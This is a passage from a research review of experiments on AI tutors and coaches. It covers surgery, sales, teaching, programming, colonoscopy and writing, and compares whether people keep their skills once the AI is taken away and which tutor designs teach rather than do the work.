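This is good evidence that the feedback works, but the study had no group with a human trainer. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) applied a similar method to troubles that managers and colleagues often hear about. Participants talked to LLM characters who had, for example, lost a job or missed a promotion, and then received comments on their replies from an LLM coach. It concludes that such practice makes people communicate with more empathy.

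Learners' ratings are weaker evidence, because people often misjudge how much they have learned. In the *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026), 25 psychotherapy students tried several ways of reviewing a practice session and rated how much each helped them learn. AI feedback with reflection on individual remarks scored 5.9 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for reflecting on the session without feedback.

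### What chess and Go players learned from computers

Practice usually needs someone to comment on it, but games are an exception because losing is itself some feedback. Chess computers went on sale in the 1970s and reached players at different times, which let researchers compare those who had access with those who didn't yet. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games, and found that access to the computers improved players' results. The computers were then much weaker than the best human players. They probably helped mainly because they were always available, while good human opponents were scarce.

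The computers were not a perfect substitute for human training partners. They didn't make typically human mistakes, so people who trained with them didn't learn to exploit such mistakes, according to Gaessler and Piezunka. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* therefore recommends mixing AI training with practice against people. A salesperson who rehearses only with simulated customers could have the same problem if those customers are more patient or more logical than real ones.

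After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top professional Go player in 2016, professionals could study programs that played better than any human teacher. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compares the quality of each human move with that of the move the AI would have chosen. The gap shrank after AlphaGo, so by this measure professionals improved.

#### Did they learn ideas or memorize moves?

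*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that the quality of players' moves rose sharply even after excluding every move that matched the AI's best move. This suggests that players did more to close the gap than memorize what the program does in common positions. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these new moves were associated with better decisions.

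The result suggests that players learned some general ideas, but it doesn't rule out memorization. A player may follow a memorized sequence and then leave it for a nearly equal move, which would count as original in the test. The study also compares two periods and has no control group of professionals without access to AI. Some players have reportedly cheated with AI in professional matches, which would make unaided skill look better than it was.

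### AI tutors in simulated surgery

The most direct comparisons between AI and human trainers come from McGill University in Montreal, where medical students practice removing a brain tumor in virtual reality. They hold a suction tool in their dominant hand and forceps in the other, and must remove the tumor without causing much bleeding or damaging healthy tissue.

Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, randomly assigned 70 students to an AI tutor, a human instructor or no feedback. The students made five short attempts, with five minutes between them for feedback, then performed a longer, more realistic operation. The AI tutor taught four things: bleeding, the force of the forceps, their acceleration, and the distance between the two instruments. Students had to reach an expert standard on bleeding and force before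 moving on to the other two.

A separate program scored each attempt from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). On the last practice attempt, students with the AI tutor averaged 0.14. Those with a human instructor averaged −0.62, which was no better than the −0.56 of students who got no feedback.

By that score, the human instructors' students did no better than students who got no feedback. But experts who watched videos of the realistic operation, without knowing how each student had trained, rated the AI's students and the instructors' students about equally. They also thought the instructors' students handled their instruments better than students without feedback. The two tests disagree partly because each group had, in effect, trained for a different one. Four of the scoring program's 16 inputs were things the AI tutor had taught, while all six of the experts' rating categories were things the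 instructors had taught.

The human instructors were also at a disadvantage because the pandemic forced them to teach remotely. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with instructors in the room and a newer AI. This AI checked the student's performance five times a second and gave a spoken instruction whenever it differed too much from an expert's for at least a second. On the fifth attempt, the AI's students scored 0.33 higher than the instructors' students, but they were still getting live instructions as they worked. On the realistic operation, which everyone performed unaided, there was no clear difference.

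*Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) describes another trial, by Sun and colleagues, in which students taught by human instructors did slightly better.

| Trial | Students, including those in other groups | AI tutor's lead on the software's score, final test | Experts' rating: AI tutor | Experts' rating: human instructor |
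|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fazlollahi and colleagues (remote instructors) | 70 | 0.53 | 4.63 | 4.40 |
| Yilmaz and colleagues (instructors in the room) | 97 | 0.03 | 4.30 | 4.11 |
| Sun and colleagues | 124 | – | 3.90 | 4.20 |

Chance could explain all three differences in the experts' ratings. Shah and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the two methods are equally good, since the trials were small. The ratings can also be unreliable. In Yilmaz and colleagues' trial, the two experts agreed on students' scores barely more often than they would have by chance, so they could easily have missed a real difference. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four studies and found that experts rated the AI's students 0.2 points higher, but the certainty of this finding was low.

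Even if the AI only matched human instructors, it would cost less because it takes up less expert time. In the first trial, it saved about 53 hours of that time, or a little over two hours for each student who would otherwise have had an instructor.

The AI also detected things that human instructors missed. In the second trial, students with a human instructor began to press harder with the forceps than they had at the start, which risks injuring the brain. The instructors couldn't see how much force a student was using, and Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that they were mostly watching the student's other hand. The instructors may also have grown tired, since their students' scores fell on the last attempt.

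#### Skills that got worse

A tutor that concentrates on four measurements may harm other aspects of students' performance. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the first trial using 180 measurements of how the students operated. Between the first and last attempts, 52 measurements outside the curriculum changed among students with the AI tutor but not among students without feedback. About nine of the 180 measurements would appear to change by chance, so most of these changes are probably real.

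Students taught by the AI did less damage to healthy tissue and reached the standard of practicing neurosurgeons on that measure. But they moved their dominant hand and removed the tumor more slowly than students without feedback, and on both measures they ended up further from the neurosurgeons' standard. The tutor had told them to control the forceps, which they held in the other hand, and they seem to have become more cautious with both hands.

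The AI's students removed tumors more slowly mostly because they didn't get faster with practice, as students without feedback did. How much this matters is debatable, because a slow, safe beginner is preferable to a fast, careless one, and the experts who watched the videos still rated the AI's students higher for economy of movement than students without feedback. Neither the tutor nor its four measurements would have revealed the problem. The researchers found it only because they looked at everything else the simulator recorded.

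### Automated feedback to teachers

Teachers seldom get useful feedback on their lessons. Only about 40% of US schools give them access to an instructional coach, according to *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms*, by Demszky, Liu and colleagues. In most trials of automated feedback, software transcribes a lesson, finds examples of a particular teaching practice and sends the teacher a report. The teacher gives the next lesson without help from the software, so if the teaching improves, this is coaching in the strict sense.

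A trial with 224 mathematics and science teachers in Utah tested feedback on "focusing questions", which press students to explain their thinking. An example is "What do you mean by the angle of the line?" rather than "What is the slope of this line?" Teachers who got the feedback asked 20% more focusing questions than teachers who didn't, though they opened only 53–65% of the emails containing it. Nothing else about their teaching changed, including how much students talked.

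Trials in online teaching found effects of a similar size. In *Can automated feedback improve teachers’ uptake of student ideas?* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2023), instructors in a large programming course built on students' contributions 13% more often when given automated feedback. There was also some evidence that students finished more assignments.

*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial of this kind of feedback. The participants were 1,030 volunteers, most of them high school students, who taught small online groups preparing for the SAT mathematics test. The feedback included moments from the tutor's own session and suggestions written by GPT-4 Turbo. It increased the practices it targeted, along with learners' reasoning aloud, by 8–15%.

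But tutors without feedback did 91.5% of the talking, and those with feedback did just as much. Tutors said that they had asked more questions but that learners often didn't answer. Showing learners how much their group had talked made no further difference. In an earlier trial of one-to-one tutoring, a live display of who was talking raised students' share of the talk by 13–14%. Tutors can probably act on such feedback more easily with one student than with ten.

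These trials show that the software is better than no feedback, which is what most teachers would otherwise get. None of them compared it with a human coach, so they can't show whether it is as good as one. The measurements also stopped while teachers were still getting feedback, and teachers may go back to their old habits once it ends.

### AI coaches for sales staff

Sales is the best-studied case of AI coaching in an ordinary job. *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomized experiments with salespeople at two financial technology companies. The AI coach analyzed recordings of the salespeople's conversations with customers and gave them feedback on how to improve.

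In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 429 salespeople to either the AI coach or a human manager. Middle-ranked staff gained the most from having the AI instead of a manager. For the lowest- and highest-ranked staff, the AI was only slightly better. It made little difference who coached these two groups, but they may still have learned a lot, since everyone got coaching.

The lowest-ranked staff had trouble because the AI gave them too much feedback to absorb. In the studies of support workers, by contrast, the weakest gained most from AI. A support worker can send a good suggested reply without understanding why it is good, but a salesperson has to understand a criticism and then work out what to do differently, which the weakest staff are likely to find hardest.

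Luo, Qin and colleagues (2020) tested this explanation in *Coaching Sales Agents?*. They limited how much feedback the AI gave and tried the new version on 100 other low-ranked salespeople, whose performance improved substantially. A human manager may limit feedback without thinking about it, by mentioning the two worst problems and leaving the rest for later.

The highest-ranked salespeople learned less from the AI because they were the most averse to taking feedback from it, and probably also because they had less left to learn. This aversion may not be universal, or may have weakened since. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers got feedback from an LLM, an expert or another trainee. The LLM's feedback identified the most mistakes, and the trainees acted on it most often. The quality of the feedback predicted whether they acted on it, but its source didn't. However, trainees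 are beginners, and top salespeople have more reason to trust their own methods.

### What human trainers add

In the third sales experiment, managers delivered the AI's feedback themselves. Among 451 low- and high-ranked salespeople, those coached this way did better than those coached by the AI alone or by a manager alone, and the low-ranked staff gained the most. The AI had analyzed the conversations more thoroughly than a manager could, and the managers were better at communicating the feedback. Managers may also have left out some of the feedback or made staff feel that somebody would notice if they ignored it, but the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also excluded middle-ranked staff, who had done well with the AI alone and might have gained less from a manager's involvement.

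*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) reports a later surgical trial that came closer to isolating what the human contributes. It divided 87 medical students into three groups. The first group heard spoken instructions from the AI whenever it detected an error. In the second, a human instructor saw the AI's alert and said exactly the same words the AI would have used. In the third, the instructor saw the alert but decided what to say.

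| Who gave the feedback | Average score on the realistic operation (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|
| AI | −0.35 |
| Human instructor using the AI's words | −0.32 |
| Human instructor using their own words | −0.14 |

Letting human instructors choose their own words made a difference on this test, while hearing a human voice made almost none. An instructor who sees a student pressing too hard can work out whether the cause is a bad grip or a misunderstanding of the task, and talk about that instead of repeating a standard warning. Students whose instructors chose their own words also reported more frustration than those taught by the AI and found the task more demanding, so Giglio and colleagues might have picked the wrong method if they had relied on a satisfaction survey.

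This result calls for caution because a single instructor taught everyone in the most successful group, and may have been a better teacher than the two who read out the AI's words. The three groups' overall scores also weren't clearly different on a practice attempt without feedback just before the realistic operation. The trial suggests that a human instructor can improve on AI teaching, but it had no group taught by a human without the AI's data. Only the sales experiment shows a human and AI together also beating a human coach alone.

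Human trainers can also teach things that the AI doesn't measure. In Yilmaz and colleagues' trial, the instructors explained the purpose of the operation, suggested a plan for removing the tumor and took over the instruments to demonstrate. Experts rated the instructors' students and the AI's students similarly, so this teaching had no obvious advantage after a 90-minute session. It might matter more in a longer course, or when a real operation doesn't go to plan. Somebody also has to decide what the AI should teach, and to notice if students are becoming safer but too slow.

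When human trainers work alongside AI, the amount of expert time needed depends on which part of the training the humans take over. The surgical instructors had to stand beside each student throughout, so adding them to the AI meant losing the saving in expert time. Sales managers only had to pass on feedback from conversations the AI had already analyzed. This takes less of a trainer's time and would suit most office jobs better than watching every attempt.

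## Do workers keep the skill when the AI is taken away?

Whether workers keep the skill depends on the task, how they use the AI and how they would have practiced without it. Programmers who learned a new tool with a chatbot understood the tool less well afterwards than those who learned without one. But people who practiced writing cover letters with an AI writing tool later wrote better ones alone. The AI tutors for surgeons and sales staff were meant to teach, while most workers use a general assistant that gives them an answer or a finished text, and anything they learn from it is a side effect.

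### How an experiment tells a coach from a steroid

Researchers randomly assign people to practice with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, which they usually aren't when people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later got 3.42 items right per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The AI help may have made them learn less, but people who find puzzles hard are also more likely to ask for help.

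A test given right after practice can't show whether an effect lasts. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people did a task, some of them with AI, and then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others, and among people with less education they did slightly better. The researchers call this "carry over" rather than "learning" because the questions came immediately and concerned the same task. An immediate test can also exaggerate harm, because people who have just lost a useful tool may be annoyed or out of rhythm for a few minutes, which would look like a loss of skill.

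What an experiment can show depends on its comparison group. If people who practiced with AI do better than people who didn't practice, the AI group learned something, but they might have learned more by practicing alone. An employer choosing between an AI tool and a human mentor needs an experiment whose comparison group had a mentor.

Researchers also use "deskilling" in two senses. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses it only for the decay of a skill that someone had and stopped using. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses it for any negative lasting effect, meaning that people make worse decisions without AI than if they had never had it. Under the second definition, a trainee is deskilled if they improved less than they would have without AI. Most of the experiments below involve people learning something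 new, so they can show missed learning but provide little evidence about experts losing what they know.

### Programmers who learned less

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chatbot that could see their code and write the entire solution. They had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

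The programmers with AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which the paper reports as a 17% difference. The gap was large, at 0.74 standard deviations. They weren't significantly faster, although all of them finished both tasks and four of the 26 without AI didn't. Some spent up to 11 minutes in total writing questions to the chatbot, which cancelled out the time it saved them. In a pilot with 20 people, AI users had been clearly faster, partly because the others got stuck on basic Python. The researchers added hints on Python syntax for the main study, and most of the speed advantage disappeared.

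The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Several of the common errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them probably taught programmers what the quiz later covered.

#### Six ways of using the same chatbot

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

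| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
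| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Programmers in the last three groups tried to understand the code, and they kept most of the learning. Those who asked the AI only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it. Those who relied on the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores.

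These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Stronger programmers may be more inclined to ask about concepts, and they would have scored well anyway. The table therefore offers good guesses about what helps, but the random assignment supports only the overall gap.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour, and participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible. Many programmers now use AI agents that write and run code with little user involvement. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further, which is plausible, but they tested only an AI assistant in a chat window.

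### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 people online. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

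| Experiment | Solved: had used AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The effect appeared after both groups had practiced for only 10 to 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get instant answers come to find ordinary effort unreasonably slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do alone.

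Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with 82% for the others. That gap of about 11 points is smaller than the overall gap of 16 points.

The first experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people with AI could pass that hurdle without knowing any arithmetic, a flaw the researchers acknowledge. The second experiment screened everyone with a test before introducing the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been due to chance. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarizes the three experiments as a loss of about 0.42 standard deviations. That figure fits the first and third experiments, but the second, which was the largest, found a loss of 0.19.

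Cheating could explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use outside AI, but in Shen and Tamkin's early pilots, 25–35% of people in the no-AI group used it anyway. Anyone in Liu and colleagues' comparison group who did the same could have kept using AI on the final problems, which would make the group look better than it was.

The tests came immediately, so they don't show whether the effect lasted until the next morning. For employers, the finding is a warning about what happens when a system goes down mid-shift, but it is much weaker evidence that months of use weaken a skill.

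### Doctors who already had the skill

The most discussed evidence that experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years.

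After the software was introduced, the date determined whether it was switched on, so the doctors still performed some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of patients examined without AI in the three months after. If using the AI caused this drop, the doctors missed an adenoma they would previously have found in six of every hundred patients they examined without it.

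#### Why a before-and-after study is weaker

The Polish study compares the same doctors at two times, with no group of doctors who never got AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists time trends, the season and a different mix of patients as possible causes. The later patients were slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

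Workload may have changed too. The same doctors performed 795 eligible colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382 in the three months after, including those done with AI. Busier doctors might look less carefully. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped settle this. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

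The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as in the main result. Published criticism also notes that this drop was not statistically significant. That objection is less convincing, because the measure varies more between patients, which makes a real decline harder to distinguish from chance. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, which is more reassuring, though these were rare.

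#### A newer study found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
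|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more while the AI was on. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did detectably better or worse afterwards than at the start. The result for experienced doctors is precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely. The result for inexperienced doctors is less clear. They had on average 17 more months of practice by the final phase and might have been expected to improve, so the lack of change could mean they missed some learning. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

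This study had no separate comparison group either, so it doesn't refute the Polish one. Both may be right, since the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software when it was on and so had little reason to start depending on it.

Other evidence from colonoscopy is more favorable to AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, linked early training with AI to better unaided work later. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". It seems too early to tell employers that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

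### Learning from a finished text

Experiments on writing have found that AI can leave people more skilled even when it does most of the work. In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) taught people five principles of clear professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some participants then practiced by rewriting a bad cover letter, either alone or with an AI tool that instantly revised the text according to the principles, while others skipped the practice. Everyone then rewrote another letter without AI. One of the researchers, Daniel Goldstein, helped devise the steroids, sneakers, coach framework.

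Among 2,238 participants, those who had practiced with AI wrote better letters than those who had practiced alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. The difference was just as large the next day. The AI group had typed about a quarter as much and reported less effort. About 65% of a separate group predicted that practicing alone would teach more.

Seeing examples of good revision may explain why people learned more with less effort. In a further experiment, some participants did no practice and only saw a letter that the AI had already revised. They improved as much as people who used the tool. Advice to use fewer words is abstract, and seeing a rambling letter cut to half its length makes it concrete. Because the researchers randomly assigned people to see the example, this is much better evidence of how people learn from AI than the patterns in the programming study.

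#### Did the AI really beat professional editors?

In another experiment, 2,997 people revised a letter alone. The next day they improved it with the AI tool, with Google searches, or with comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years' experience. When they worked on a new letter without help, people who had used the AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those who had worked with an editor.

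The score favored the AI because it measured how well a letter followed the five principles, which the tool applied to every text. GPT-4o gave the scores, but another company's model and human raters broadly agreed with it. When people instead read pairs of letters and picked the applicant they would rather interview, the AI and editor groups did equally well, at 51% each. So the AI, which answers instantly, matched an experienced editor on the measure job seekers care about and did better on the score.

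The experiments involved a single session and one kind of document. Lira and colleagues caution that the result may not apply to mathematics or programming, where a correct answer often doesn't show how someone reached it.

### Gains that were still there a week later

Contractor and Reyes used a longer delay and more demanding material. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ChatGPT, and about two-thirds of those did. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, then came back about a week later to take another test and write a new essay, all without AI.

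Students with access to AI scored 63% on the first test, while the others scored 56%. A week later, the two groups scored about 55% and 50%. The AI group's first essays, written with AI at hand, were hardly better than the other students'. Their second essays had a clearer style and answered the question more directly, although the improvement in overall quality could be due to chance. They spent as long on the task as the other students, but spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching.

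Students with AI also broke the rules more often during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the gain on that test.

The researchers divided AI users by what they had asked for. Students who had ChatGPT write text for them produced first essays 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. Students who asked for explanations had almost no advantage on the first essay and were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the second, which could be chance. Their later test scores were 0.29 standard deviations above the comparison group's, against 0.19 for students who had ChatGPT write for them, but the margins of error overlap heavily. The evidence that asking for explanations works better is therefore only suggestive. Students who delegated the writing ended up no worse than students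 who never had AI.

Contractor and Reyes collected 13 other randomized experiments on students, and the average lasting gain was 0.18 standard deviations. They left out experiments on working professionals, so the average may not apply to a workplace.

### The results side by side

| Study and task | Comparison | Delay before the test | Assisted gain | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin: new programming library | Instructions and web search | None | No clear time saving | −0.74 SD |
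| Liu and colleagues: fractions | Practice alone | None | More problems solved | −0.42 SD |
| Liu and colleagues: fractions, improved design | Practice alone | None | More problems solved | −0.19 SD |
| Liu and colleagues: reading | Practice alone | None | More problems solved | −0.42 SD |
| Budzyń and colleagues: colonoscopy | Same doctors, earlier | Days without AI over three months | – | −6 percentage points |
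| Pedersen and colleagues: colonoscopy, experienced | Same doctors, earlier | Months after removal | None detected | None detected |
| Pedersen and colleagues: colonoscopy, inexperienced | Same doctors, earlier | Months after removal | +8 percentage points | None detected |
| Lira and colleagues: cover letters | Practice alone | One day | +1.22 SD | +0.29 SD |
| Lira and colleagues: cover letters | Professional editors | None | +0.76 SD | +0.20 SD |
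| Contractor and Reyes: knowledge test | Other resources, no AI | One week | – | +0.27 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes: essay | Other resources, no AI | One week | +0.17 SD (could be chance) | +0.20 SD (could be chance) |

SD stands for standard deviation. The first cover-letter row comes from the repeat experiment that added the example-only group, which is why its next-day figure is a little lower than the one above.

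Some studies find no lasting effect. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without technical training could do data science with AI, but not once it was taken away. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, and in Hofman and colleagues' terms it is a sneaker. Support workers who had closely followed an AI's suggestions still handled chats faster during software outages, which looks more like coaching.

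### Why do the results disagree?

The quality of the AI doesn't explain why some studies found harm and others found benefits. Shen and Tamkin's programmers and Contractor and Reyes's students both used GPT-4o, with opposite results. The delay before testing doesn't explain it either, because all the randomized experiments that found harm tested people immediately, and those that found benefits also found them on an immediate test.

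Patterns within three of the studies fit the popular explanation that people learn when they ask AI for explanations but not when they ask for answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out that these trials randomized only who had access, and people chose how to use it. The differences in learning may therefore reflect differences between the people who chose each use. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they used the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who used it for hints solved 76%, and those who ignored it solved 89%. The comparison group solved 77%. Neither the comparison group nor the people who ignored the AI had used it, so the 12-point gap between them must come from who they were or from chance. Some of the difference between people who sought answers and those who sought hints probably has the same origin. The cover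 letters are also a direct counterexample to the popular explanation, because people there got a finished text and still learned from it.

A better version of the explanation is that keeping the skill depends partly on how much of the method a person can see in the answer. A revised letter shows every change the writer should have made, while the answer to a fraction problem is just a number. Code falls in between because people can read the solution but can't see which mistakes it avoids. The results for participants who saw only an example support this explanation for letters. A proper test would vary how much of the method the AI reveals on one task, and mathematics would be a good choice.

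The comparison groups differed just as much. People who practiced cover letters alone did no better the next day than people who hadn't practiced, so the AI was being compared with practice that had almost no effect. In the fraction experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution. The comparison group therefore got a dozen rounds of practice with feedback, while people who copied the AI's answers had few mistakes to learn from. The programmers without AI got similar feedback from their error messages. AI seems to help most when people would otherwise practice badly, and to do harm when it replaces practice that already worked.

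People's reasons for learning may matter too. The students earned lottery tickets for good test scores and knew that their understanding counted. Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same whatever they answered, and the programmers were told to hurry. Nobody has yet randomly varied people's reasons for learning, but most jobs are probably more like the programmers' situation, because workers have deadlines and aren't tested on what they learn.

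### When does losing a skill matter?

Losing a skill matters little if AI always does the task correctly, but it matters more if the AI is sometimes unavailable. The Polish doctors worked without AI on many days, and the patients they saw on those days depended on what the doctors could spot unaided. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models an employer who faces this risk and can either leave a task to AI or keep the worker involved. Keeping the worker involved reduces output now but builds skill for when the AI fails. In the model, a worker who is less capable than the AI loses skill if their involvement falls below a minimum level, and they lose it faster the further behind the AI they are. An employer who looks only at current output will tend to involve the worker too little.

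Checking the AI's work is the more common problem, because it arises even when the AI never goes down. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in 5 of every 100 jobs. A reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes lets one through, and a reviewer who catches half lets through two or three. Reviewing AI-written code requires debugging, the ability that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. A company could have junior programmers produce working code with AI for a year and then find that they can't safely review it. If the AI improves until it makes one mistake in 10,000 jobs, a weak reviewer will miss far fewer mistakes, though how much that matters depends on how bad a single mistake can be.

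Some skills also help people learn others. A calculator can handle fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that somebody who never understood them will struggle with algebra. This is a reason to worry more about beginners than about experts who are out of practice.

Skills that experts lose are easier to notice, and probably easier to restore, than skills that beginners never learn. According to *AI as Teammate*, deskilling shows up when someone does worse on an assessment they used to pass, and the obvious remedy is to bring back the practice that AI replaced. A beginner's missed learning shows up only in a comparison with people who learned without AI, and those people become harder to find as AI spreads.

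## Which designs make AI teach rather than do the work?

The designs that teach best make people try a problem themselves and then help them understand what they got wrong. Hiding the answer isn't enough. Most of the evidence comes from schools, where the gains over ordinary practice have been small. Nearly every teaching design slows people down, which makes these designs unattractive to workers with deadlines and to employers who can see how much workers produce now but not how skilled they will be next year.

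### The same model with and without guardrails

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared two GPT-4 assistants at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students practiced math in four 90-minute sessions in fall 2023. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had an assistant that worked much like ChatGPT, and a third had a tutor that gave hints instead of answers. Teachers helped build the tutor and supplied it with correct solutions and common student mistakes. All the students then took an exam without AI.

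| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The ordinary assistant was what Hofman and colleagues call a steroid, and the guarded tutor was what they call a sneaker. Students who had used the guarded tutor knew no more than those who had practiced from a textbook, but they believed they had done better, so a survey asking whether the AI had helped them learn would have been misleading.

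The trial doesn't show that the hints alone prevented the harm, because the guarded tutor also had the correct solution to each problem. The ordinary assistant had to work out each solution and could get it wrong. This difference may also explain why the guarded tutor raised practice scores more, even though it withheld answers.

### Six ways to leave work for the user

A guarded tutor combines several design choices, each of which asks something different of the user.

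| Design | What the user has to do | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt first | Produce an answer, however rough, before seeing the AI's | The length of the attempt |
| Hints before answers | Work out the remaining steps | Several exchanges instead of one |
| Explanations | Follow the reasoning behind an answer | Reading time |
| Worked examples | Study a finished solution and reuse its method | Little, since people can skim |
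| Marking uncertain passages | Check the parts that the AI has marked | Grows with the number of marks |
| Withdrawing help | Do more of each task alone as skill grows | Slower work after each reduction |

#### Attempts and explanations

In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had about 1,200 people practice high-school-level problems. The researchers varied whether people had to try each problem before seeing the answer, and whether they also saw an LLM's explanation. On new problems without help, people who had seen explanations did better than those who had seen only correct answers, and the benefit was largest for people who had tried the problems first. Because the researchers decided who got explanations, this is stronger evidence than comparisons of people who chose to ask for them.

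Trying a problem before seeing the explanation probably helps because it shows people which step they can't do, so they know what to look for in the explanation. This takes the most time on hard problems, where people may struggle for a while without making progress.

In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned less than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. That is reassuring for practice problems, but at work a wrong explanation may also lead to a wrong decision.

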